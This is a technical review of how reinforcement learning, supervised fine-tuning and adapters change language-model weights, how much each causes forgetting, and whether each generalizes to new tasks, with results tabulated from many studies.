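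Small changes to the weights can also matter more than large ones. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with SFT and RL at the same learning rate and on the same amount of data, then undid a random half of the changes. The RL model's average score on six reasoning tests fell from 35.5 to 29.9 percent. The SFT model's fell only from 29.3 to 28.4 percent, and undoing a tenth of its changes slightly improved it. In a separate comparison, SFT moved the weights much farther than RL in every layer. Many of SFT's changes apparently contribute little to test scores, while RL's smaller changes are harder to remove without lowering them.

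In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests on a small image classifier, the distance the weights moved predicted forgetting less well than KL divergence on the new task did. The best of several measures of weight change explained 58 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96 percent for KL divergence. Some models changed a lot without forgetting, while others forgot after small changes.

### Directions and rank

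A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Singular value decomposition splits it into simpler parts:

W = σ₁ × u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂ × u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each part responds to one pattern in the input (v) and produces one pattern in the output (u), with strength σ. These patterns are called singular directions, and the principal directions are those with the greatest strength. For example, a matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere triples the first number in its input and leaves the second unchanged, so its principal direction is that of the first number.

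The rank of a matrix is the number of parts whose strength isn't zero. Rank has little to do with sparsity. If training changes only the diagonal of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, it changes 0.1 percent of the weights, but the change can have the full rank of 1,000. If it adds 0.001 to every weight, the change has a rank of only 1.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the weight changes from RL had more than 99 percent of the highest possible rank. Shenfeld and colleagues found full rank after SFT as well, so rank doesn't distinguish the two methods. A change can also have full rank when nearly all of it lies along one direction, because a little random noise is enough to give almost any matrix full rank.

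Zhu and colleagues found that RL barely rotated the principal directions and left their strengths almost unchanged, while SFT changed both much more. In one comparison, the SFT and RL models had started from the same Qwen3 14B base model and reached similar maths scores. Models trained with RL to use tools, and models trained with DPO, also kept their principal directions nearly intact.

They explain this with what they call the Three-Gate Theory. The first gate limits the size of each step. For a small change Δ in the weights,

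KL(new model‖old model) ≈ ½ × ΔᵀFΔ

where F, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's probabilities react to a change in each direction. In the toy model with one weight, F is 0.25 at the start, so raising the weight by 0.5 should give a KL divergence of ½ × 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.031. The exact value is 0.030. If a step can't raise the KL divergence above K, and F is at least μ in every direction the step uses, the length of the step is at most about √(2K/μ). On-policy RL keeps each step small in this sense even without a KL penalty, partly through clipping.

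The second gate is the structure of the pretrained model. Zhu and colleagues argue that RL mostly moves the weights in directions to which the model is less sensitive, because changes in very sensitive directions use up the KL allowance quickly. They take the principal directions to be the sensitive ones. The third gate is rounding, which hides the smallest changes.

Larger changes of the same shape can rotate a matrix's principal directions further. If training adds 0.1 to both zeros of the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal, the principal direction rotates by about 3 degrees and its strength rises from 3 to 3.005. If it adds 1 instead, the direction rotates by 22.5 degrees and the strength rises to 3.41. The mathematical results behind the second gate also limit rotation by limiting the size of the change. SFT usually makes much larger changes than RL, so it would rotate the principal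 directions more even if it had no preference for them.

For more direct evidence, Zhu and colleagues identified "principal weights", the individual weights that contribute most to the principal directions. RL changed these less often than expected by chance, and changed small weights more often. But they measured this with rounded weights, and rounding hides changes to large weights more than changes to small ones. Principal weights tend to be large, so the third gate alone may explain part of RL's apparent avoidance of them. Comparing 32-bit weights could separate the two effects.

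They also ran RL on a 1.5-billion-weight model while allowing only some of its weights to change. The scores are averages over four maths tests:

| Weights allowed to change | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal weights | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| All except the principal weights | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small or non-principal weights | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
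| A random selection | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights worked worst, as the theory predicts, but it was just 1.5 points behind training the other half. Most of the benefit of RL doesn't seem to depend on exactly which weights are trained.

### What two RL runs have in common

Different RL runs from the same model tend to change some of the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model twice with different random seeds, and about 60 percent of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues found a similar excess overlap among five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. The changed weights formed stripes across the matrices. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the pretrained model influences which weights RL changes. Rounding could account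 for some of the overlap, since weights that start small are easier to change in every run.

To test whether the structure of the pretrained model was responsible, Zhu and colleagues rewrote parts of Qwen3 4B without changing what it did. In an attention head, the value matrix produces a list of numbers that the output matrix then transforms. If the value matrix is changed to rotate this list and the output matrix is changed to undo the rotation, the model's predictions stay the same but the individual weights are different. They rotated two layers, and in one of them also changed the order of the attention heads. After RL, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance level in those two layers and stayed high in the others.

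The test shows that the positions of the changed weights depend on how the pretrained model is parameterized. It is weaker evidence that RL avoids principal directions. Reordering the heads moves each weight to a new position, so the positions of the changed weights would stop matching those in the original model under almost any explanation. Rotation also changes which weights are small and therefore easy to change. Rotating the changes back before measuring the overlap would make the comparison more informative.

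Two runs can change the same weights in very different directions. If one run changes two weights by +1 and +1, and another changes them by +1 and −1, the overlap is complete but the two changes are at right angles. Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of RL models, each pair trained from the same starting model, and found that the changes within each pair were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer. They conclude that each RL run finds its own shortcut, while SFT runs converge on shared directions. However, they measured only RL models. Unrelated changes to millions of weights are almost always nearly perpendicular, so showing that RL is unusual would require the same comparison for SFT models.

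Their merging experiments do suggest a difference between SFT and RL. Merging combines models without further training, for example by averaging their weights. Two 7-billion-weight RL models solved 72.5 and 80.1 percent of the problems in a maths test, but their average solved only 63.0 percent, less than the 71.5 percent solved by the model both had started from. The average of two SFT models solved 71.9 percent, slightly more than the better of the pair. With smaller models the contrast was weaker, and averaging two SFT models also lowered the score on this test. The SFT and RL models came from different developers and differed in more than the training method. Perpendicular changes alone also can't explain the damage, because if the effects of two changes simply added up, averaging would preserve half of each.

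### Adapters and continual pretraining

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses the idea of rank to make training cheaper. Instead of changing a weight matrix W, it freezes W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

new matrix = W + BA

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so there are 8,192 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. With a rank of 16, there are about 131,000. The change BA can affect every entry of the matrix, but its rank can't exceed the one chosen.

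LoRA can help show how complex a change each training method needs. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full training on code and maths, using both continual pretraining on billions of tokens and SFT on instructions. LoRA generally learned less of the new material, especially in continual pretraining. They also measured how many singular directions accounted for most of the change in a fully trained model, which is a better measure than rank because it ignores directions with almost no strength. After continual pretraining on code, this number was 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, and it grew as the model trained on more text.

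Wu and colleagues found that 2.3 percent of the weights were the same in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and listed the training between the two as SFT. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that Alibaba made by training further on a very large collection of maths text, so this appears to be a sparsity figure for continual pretraining. A low figure is to be expected from the arithmetic of rounding. Olmo 3's midtraining used a peak learning rate of 0.0002, a hundred times the rate of its RL stage. A single step of that size is enough to change the stored value of a weight near 0.02.

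None of these studies compares all three routes on equal terms. A fair comparison would require training the same model by each route, storing the weights in 32 bits, and reporting the size and direction of the changes at matched learning rates or matched gains in performance. Until then, the claim that continual pretraining changes a model's weights most, SFT less and RL least is plausible, but that ordering mostly reflects the learning rates and amounts of text that developers choose.

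### How much information does an answer provide?

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab reported that low-rank adapters (LoRA) can match full training in RL, even with a rank of 1. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to RL having little effect on the principal directions. They also tested PiSSA, an adapter that starts aligned with those directions. It did no better than ordinary LoRA, and at high learning rates its training often collapsed earlier.

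Schulman and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that RL has little information to store. If an answer can only pass or fail, its score provides at most one bit. The exact amount depends on p, the chance that the model's answer is correct:

information per score = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This gives 1 bit for p = 0.5, 0.81 bits for p = 0.25 and 0.08 bits for p = 0.01, regardless of the answer's length. In SFT, by contrast, every token of the example answer provides information, and a token the model gave a probability of 0.5 provides 1 bit.

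Olmo 3 Think's first RL run used 768,000 answers. If every score had been either pass or fail, the scores would have provided at most 768,000 bits, or 96 kilobytes. LIMA's 1,000 fine-tuning examples contain about 750,000 tokens, so at one bit per token they provide almost as much information as that maximum. A rank-1 adapter on every attention and feed-forward matrix of LLaMA2-7B has about 2.5 million trainable numbers, which should be more than enough to store the information from the scores.

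This argument explains why a small adapter can be enough, but it doesn't limit how many weights change or how far they move. One bit can determine whether a gradient step raises or lowers the probability of an answer, and that step changes almost every weight in the model. Much of the movement may also be noise from the random sampling of the model's answers. When all the weights are trained, RL produces changes of nearly full rank, even though a rank-1 change can be enough for the same performance.

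The limit also applies only to pass-or-fail scores, so it doesn't cover on-policy distillation. And Vergara-Browne and colleagues showed with short programs that a small amount of information can have large effects.

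## Does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

In most published comparisons, a model trained on a new task with RL keeps more of its earlier abilities than the same model trained on that task with SFT. Three research groups reported this at about the same time, and two of them credited on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own answers. In November 2026, a fourth group showed that SFT with smaller steps can learn nearly as much and forget far less than the earlier comparisons suggested. On-policy training still has an advantage on some tasks, but a smaller one.

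### Gains on a new task, losses on old ones

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with the same prompts for SFT and GRPO. The example answers for SFT came from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry. GRPO's reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. They measured forgetting with six unrelated tests of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction-following and coding. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

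A model that learns little usually forgets little, so comparing one SFT model with one RL model could be misleading. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method, using different settings, and plotted each model's score on the new task against its average score on the old ones. For each method, the best models form a trade-off curve, along which a higher score on the new task comes with a lower score on the old ones. RL's curves were nearly flat, so the old scores hardly changed as the new one rose. SFT's curves sloped down, most steeply in maths, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones. In chemistry and tool use, SFT's old scores fell little at first, then quickly as its accuracy on the new task approached RL's.

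The learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT and from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for RL. Developers usually give SFT a much higher rate than RL, but the ranges here were too similar for that to explain the result.

The researchers also checked whether the SFT models did worse on the old tests only because they answered in the wrong format. They took an RL model and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task, fed both random Wikipedia paragraphs, and compared their internal activations with the starting model's. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities between paragraphs as in the starting model, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. SFT had changed how the model processed unrelated text as well as how it phrased its answers.

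### KL divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under either method. The best they found was KL(starting model‖trained model), measured only on prompts from the new task. They tested it on an image network small enough to retrain hundreds of times. The network had learned to recognise clothing and to name any digit of the same parity as a handwritten one, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

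One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another split the even digits between 0 and 4 and the odd ones between 1 and 5. RL rewarded any digit of the right parity. The methods had different trade-off curves, but when the researchers plotted forgetting against KL divergence, all the runs fell on a single curve. KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared with 71 percent in the language models.

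If KL divergence matters more than the training method, SFT should forget little when its data keeps the divergence small. For each image, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which mix of correct labels was closest to the network's original probabilities. SFT on those labels forgot less than RL. They could calculate this because the network had only ten labels to choose from, whereas a language model has far too many possible answers. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model is more practical, and it matched RL's trade-off.

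RL differs from SFT in two ways that could account for its smaller divergence. The model learns from its own answers, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
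| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE amounts to rejection sampling with fresh answers from the current model, and SimPO is related to DPO. The two methods in the top row retained old abilities about equally well, and SimPO forgot about as much as SFT. Training the model on its own answers therefore protected its old abilities, while learning from mistakes made little difference. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process images. When these models learned to solve jigsaw puzzles, SFT on answers like those RL produces preserved more of their knowledge than ordinary SFT did.

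### Why reweighting stays close

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and both B and C are correct. If the model drops A and keeps B three times as likely as C, its new probabilities are 0, 0.75 and 0.25. If it instead imitates examples that all give C, they become 0, 0 and 1. Both versions are always right, but they lie at different distances from the start:

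- Reweighting its own answers: KL(new‖start) = 0.75 × log(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.1) = 0.92
- Imitating C: KL(new‖start) = 1 × log(1/0.1) = 2.30

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting one. In their proof, each update reweights the model's answers as above and then fits the policy to the result. The proof requires the family of possible policies to have a simple geometric structure, which the families given by neural networks generally lack.

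In practice, gradient steps also don't reweight the answers exactly. If the model in the example has one adjustable score for each answer, a step with a learning rate of 1 changes the scores of A, B and C by −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. B goes from 3 times as likely as C to about 3.4 times, and further steps widen the gap. But even if the model eventually gave only B, the divergence would be 1.20, well below the divergence from imitating C.

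A bigger gap in the argument is that the theorem concerns KL(new‖start), while the best predictor of forgetting was KL(start‖new). In the example, KL(start‖new) is infinite for both final policies because A's probability falls to zero. If every dropped answer keeps a probability of 0.01, it is 2.09 for reweighting and 3.25 for imitating C, so reweighting stays closer to the starting policy by both measures. The two measures may rank policies differently in a real network, where the same weights affect the answers to every prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that RL minimises KL(start‖new). It also doesn't cover old tasks, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why a shift on new prompts damages other abilities.

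### Old and new peaks

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared SFT and GRPO on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, SFT on a larger model's answers raised its score on the new task by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on the other tasks by an average of 38.5. GRPO raised its score on the new task by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks.

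This seems to contradict what the two methods minimise. SFT minimises KL(example answers‖model), while RL with a KL penalty of strength β minimises KL(model‖target), where

target(y) ∝ π_start(y) × exp(reward(y)/β)

The direction of KL divergence that RL minimizes hardly penalizes the model for ignoring some of the target's common answers, so one might expect RL to concentrate on a few answers and drop the rest.

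Chen and colleagues simulated this using bell curves to represent old knowledge and a new task. When the model was a single bell curve, SFT forgot slightly less than RL, as is usually expected. By the time the model's overlap with the new task had grown by 0.9, its overlap with old knowledge had dropped by 0.64 under SFT's objective and 0.70 under RL's. They also tested a model with two peaks, one already covering old knowledge and one free to move. Training with RL's objective moved the free peak to the new task and left the old one almost intact. Training with SFT's objective also shifted probability from the old peak to the new task, and the overlap with old knowledge fell by 0.12. RL also forgot old knowledge when the new task was very far from the free peak.

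The simulation shows that RL's objective can preserve old knowledge, but it drew RL's samples from both of the model's peaks, whereas in real training the model answers only prompts from the new task. SFT trained only on samples from the new task, without replay, so nothing in its data preserved the old peak. SFT also needed a learning rate 15 times as high as RL's to reach the new task in the time allowed.

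Experiments on the language models support the on-policy explanation more directly. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Plain REINFORCE, without GRPO's advantage estimates, learned less but generally forgot little. SFT on correct answers written by the starting model caused severe forgetting, but generating fresh answers before each pass over the data made the forgetting mild or eliminated it. This takes less compute than generating new answers at every step, as RL does.

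The same experiments fit the KL account less well. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL(start‖new) and forgetting was only 0.52. When a Llama model with 1 billion weights learned general knowledge from its own earlier answers, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks with a divergence of 39.3. With a larger model's answers, it lost less (28.9 points) despite a larger divergence (48.4). GRPO on arithmetic puzzles produced a divergence of 70.6 and no loss. Training on text close to the model's own was evidently not enough to prevent forgetting, though the learning rate of 0.0001 in these SFT runs may have contributed to it.

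### Seven tasks in a row

Forgetting may matter more when a model learns one task after another. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles images and text, on seven tasks in turn. After the last task, the SFT model scored an average of 10.4 points below its best on each task, and the GRPO model 2.3 points below. On MMMU, a general test with images, SFT lowered the score from 52.1 to 40.1 percent, while GRPO raised it to 54.2 percent.

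These differences may have causes other than the method. SFT's learning rate was ten times RL's. GRPO also learned less on one of the tasks, reaching 41.3 percent on questions about medical images while SFT reached 62.2 percent. Another RL algorithm, ReMax, lost 12.1 points on a test of general knowledge under one style of prompt, so RL doesn't always protect old abilities.

Lai and colleagues propose that RL makes smaller updates when rewards vary little. They derive the approximation

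expected damage from an RL update ≈ variance of the reward × damage from an SFT update

where "damage" measures how strongly an update affects the weights that matter for old tasks. For a pass-or-fail reward, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer, so it never exceeds 0.25. However, this derivation uses the reward minus a baseline. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes the average squared advantage 1 in any group with mixed scores and cancels the variance factor. RLOO, an algorithm without that division, forgot about as much as GRPO (2.1 points). Reward variance is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation. The 2026 conference abstract of *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* instead credits a "selective update mechanism".

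### SFT with gentler settings

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) argues that the forgetting researchers had blamed on off-policy data came largely from their choice of training settings. Developers usually choose the learning rate and batch size that give the best score on the new task, without checking what the model forgets.

Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B to use tools. When they lowered the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.00001 and the batch size from 64 to 16, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but retained 9.27 points more of its old abilities. The tool-use test had only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is a difference of one question, averaged over three runs. On instruction-following, the starting model scored 73 percent, the model trained with the lower settings scored 70 percent, and the model trained with the higher settings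 scored 40 percent.

They also reran four of the comparisons from *Retaining by Doing*. In each cell below, the first number is the change in points on the new task and the second is the average change on other tasks:

| Model and new task | SFT, earlier settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, following instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
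| Llama 1B, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, following instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

For the 8B model on general knowledge, SFT matched GRPO with no average loss on other tasks. In the other three rows, gentler settings removed most of the forgetting, but GRPO still learned more, retained more or did both. GRPO might also have improved with tuning, because Joshi and colleagues used only the settings they could establish from the earlier work. There is some doubt about the SFT settings too, because the appendix to *Retaining by Doing* gives a learning rate of 0.000005 for 8B models, while its published training script uses 0.00005, the rate used in the rerun.

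In the first row, the smaller batch meant eight times as many steps, each about a fifth as large. The weights could therefore have moved farther in total, so the gentler runs did not simply train less. Joshi and colleagues found no clear difference in how far the weights had moved between runs that forgot badly and runs that didn't. They also found no warning sign in the loss on the new task, so developers still have to test some old abilities to choose good settings. A small set of tests may be enough, since three tests, covering general knowledge, maths and refusals of harmful requests, led to the same choices as the full set of nine.

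The reply is less convincing for the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues. Their SFT runs already included a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16, and their trade-off curves show the best results from all the settings they tried. Joshi and colleagues used a larger model and didn't run GRPO on the chemistry and tool-use tasks. So it is still unclear why the two groups found such different amounts of forgetting.

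### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Joshi and colleagues mainly compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which Shenfeld and other researchers had proposed as an on-policy way to learn from example answers. For each prompt, SDFT works as follows:

1. The model being trained, called the student, writes its own answer without seeing the example.
2. A teacher, which is a slowly changing copy of the same model, reads the prompt and the example answer. It then assigns probabilities to each next token in the student's answer.
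3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss for each answer is

loss = sum over tokens of KL(teacher, with the example‖student, without it)

After each step, the teacher's weights become (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × student's weights, with α set to 0.01 or 0.05. The method resembles DeepSeek's on-policy distillation, but the teacher needs no special training because the example in its prompt gives it the extra information.

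The original description of SDFT puts the student first in the KL divergence, but SDFT's developers later clarified that their experiments put the teacher first, as SFT does. SDFT still forgot little, which suggests that the source of the training text affects forgetting more than the direction of the divergence does.

Joshi and colleagues tuned both methods to maximise the gain on the new task minus the average loss on nine old abilities, using Qwen 2.5 7B:

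| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | SDFT gain | SDFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods were about equally good on the first two tasks. SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam, where SFT's gain fell to 7.3 points and SDFT's only to 18.5 when the loss of old abilities was limited to 3 points. SDFT also retained old abilities over a wider range of learning rates, although high rates caused catastrophic forgetting with both methods. SDFT needed about 1.9 times as much compute for training as SFT, because the student has to generate answers.

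### How much of the on-policy account survives?

SFT on another model's answers can teach a new task with almost no forgetting, so off-policy data doesn't always cause severe forgetting. The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that a model is less likely to forget when it learns from its own answers, and that the training settings then need less careful tuning. The results for SDFT, the smaller Llama model and the four-way test on chemistry are consistent with this.

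Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, offer a reason why SFT might still have some disadvantage even when every example is correct. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, but a teacher may favour one of them. SFT trains the model to copy that preference, while a reward for correctness gives all three the same score.

In their simplified model, every phrasing has a score and the language model outputs the highest-scoring one. Suppose that for an old question, two phrasings of the right answer score 1.2 each and two phrasings of a wrong answer score 1.0 each. SFT on a new task might teach the language model to prefer one style, which raises one of the wrong phrasings to 1.5 and lowers the other to 0.5. The wrong answer still averages 1.0, but one of its phrasings now has the highest score, so the language model gets the old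 question wrong.

Liang and colleagues prove that this can happen under SFT for at least part of training, while RL makes no errors. Their model is linear and starts with no preference among phrasings, and their RL calculates the average reward exactly instead of estimating it from samples. The proof therefore establishes a possible cause of forgetting, but doesn't show how much of the forgetting in language models that cause explains.

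### Counting individual answers

A model's average score can stay the same even when it forgets. If it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before and after training, it may have lost 15 correct answers and gained 15 others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted these changes question by question. They used 12 multiple-choice benchmarks to compare nearly 30 published models, including continually pretrained ones, with their starting points.

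Some answers change because of lucky guesses. With k options per question, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of correct answers that chance alone would turn into wrong ones as

(share wrong before / (k − 1)) × share wrong after

For 100 questions with four options and 80 percent accuracy before and after, the correction is (0.20/3) × 0.20 = 1.3 percent, which reduces the 15 lost answers to 13.7. This is probably too small a correction. The formula implies about 6.7 lucky guesses before training, and if the model still doesn't know those answers, three quarters of its new guesses will be wrong, which alone would produce five lost answers.

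The pattern of losses and gains depended on the kind of training:

| Training | Correct answers lost | Correct answers gained |
|---|---|---|
| Continual pretraining on code or maths | Few to moderate, across most subjects | Few |
| Instruction tuning | Few to moderate, most in culture and general knowledge | Moderate, mainly in maths |
| SFT or RL on reasoning, from a base model | Mostly few, more in culture and general knowledge | Many in maths and logic |
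| SFT on small reasoning datasets, from an instruction-tuned model | Few | Few |
| SFT or RL on large reasoning datasets, from an instruction-tuned model | Varied | Varied |

Larger models usually forgot less. Among the continually pretrained models, those specialised in maths forgot significantly more than the coding models. Harmon and colleagues grouped SFT and RL together for reasoning because the two behaved similarly, so their results don't confirm a general advantage for RL. The results don't rule one out either, because the published models differed in data, size and training length. These differences also prevent a fair ranking of continual pretraining against SFT and RL.

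Some of the apparent forgetting came from how models formatted their answers. When asked who was president of the United States, a model trained further on code might add a program after its reply, making the answer hard for grading software to find. Including a few worked examples in the prompt greatly reduced the measured forgetting. Joshi and colleagues saw a related pattern at their highest learning rate, where scores fell 20 to 49 points on tests that required a written answer but only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options.

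## Can each route teach a model something it could not do before?

Training on documents or example answers can teach a model new facts, as the experiments with invented metals and recent news events showed. New skills are harder to recognise, because a model that solves more problems after training may have learned a method that also works elsewhere, or it may have become more consistent at something it could already do.

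Researchers disagree about whether skills learned through SFT carry over to new tasks as well as skills learned through RL. Early evidence strongly favored RL, but most of the gap closes when the SFT data is larger and more varied. Researchers also disagree about whether RL adds ability or only helps a model use its existing ability more reliably. On familiar problems, RL mostly improves reliability. It can also help a model solve harder problems if the model already has the basic skills and occasionally succeeds at them.

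### New rules for a card game

The best-known evidence that RL carries over to changed tasks better than SFT comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used each method to train Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that handles text and images, on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt included the rule in force. In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through real streets. Training used compass directions such as "northeast", and the test used relative ones such as "slightly left".

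Chu and colleagues began with a round of SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using equal amounts of computation. They also changed what the model saw between training and testing. They trained it on black cards and tested it on red ones, or trained it in New York and tested it in other cities.

| Change between training and test | Start | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
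| Card values (images) | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words (text) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words (images) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour (images) | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City (images) | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

(The card rows give the share of games solved. The rows for direction words give the share of individual moves that were right.)

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. But the starting model already made 80.8 percent of moves correctly with the new direction words, so SFT destroyed a skill the model already had rather than failing to teach it a new one. On the card game with new values, RL gained only three or four points, and most of the gap between the two methods came from SFT's decline.

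RL's gain also depended on how many times per game a program could check the model's answer. The program returned a message about each answer, and the model could then try again. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one check per game, RL raised the score on new card values by 0.48 points. With ten checks, it raised the score by 5.99 points.

RL also didn't work from every starting point. Without any SFT, the model gave long, rambling answers from which the program couldn't extract a result, and every RL run failed. After too much SFT, RL couldn't restore the model's ability to follow new rules. The image version of the card game is a less clean comparison, because SFT did poorly there even under the training rule, and ten further runs with other settings didn't fix it. The model became worse at recognising the cards. Chu and colleagues suspect that this happened because each example contains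 many reasoning tokens and only a few that name the cards, so the reasoning tokens dominated the loss.

### What SFT had learned instead

A model that fails under new rules may be unable to play the game, or it may still be playing well by the old rules. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) distinguished these two cases in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their models learned Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompt renamed these commands, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4.

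After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98 percent of puzzles with the old command names and none with the new ones. Lin and colleagues then tested it with prompts that listed the new names while the software still accepted only the old ones, and the model solved 93 percent of the puzzles. It had learned to solve the puzzles but ignore the line that names the commands, because that line was the same in every training example.

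The remedy was to vary the line. For each training example, Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands with random words and stated in the prompt what each word meant. They also tried examples with worked reasoning in place of bare answers. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban:

| Training | Old names | Numbers as names | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
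| SFT on answers, varied names | 91% | 89% | 9% | 0% |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 3% |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied names | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| RL | 90% | 69% | 10% | 0% |

Of the two changes to SFT, varied names solved the problem of new instructions, but only worked reasoning helped with harder puzzles. In the card game, some test hands contained numbers from 14 to 19, which never appeared in training. SFT on bare answers solved 2 percent of these hands, SFT with both changes solved 84 percent, and RL solved 69 percent. RL kept a lead in one case, hands of five cards, where a Llama model solved 37 percent after RL and 23 percent after the best SFT.

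This comparison did not test RL at its strongest. On Sokoban, RL rewarded the model for choosing the same move as an expert program, which left little room to discover other solutions, and the Llama model solved only 43 percent of the puzzles it had trained on. Lin and colleagues also took the worked reasoning from another model, Qwen3-8B, which they had trained with RL on the same tasks. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and kept the correct ones. The experiment shows that a model can learn a transferable skill through the SFT loss, but from examples that RL had helped to produce.

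### Giving SFT as many answers as RL

RL usually trains on several answers to each question, while SFT often gets one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested how much this matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths problems and measured its average score on 12 tests outside mathematics, including science, planning and questions in Chinese. GRPO sampled eight answers to each problem. For SFT, they took answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the RL-trained copy of Qwen2.5-7B itself:

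| Training on maths | Answers used | Average on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.8 |
| RL | About 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's answers | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | About 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's answers | About 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT on a mix, 90% from the RL-trained model | About 138,000 | 44.4 |

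With equal numbers of answers, SFT matched RL, and the mixed dataset scored 0.6 points higher. It is safer to treat this lead as a tie, because it is about as large as the statistical uncertainty from the choice of test questions, and Hou and colleagues trained each model only once. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mix scored 42.6 and RL 42.5.

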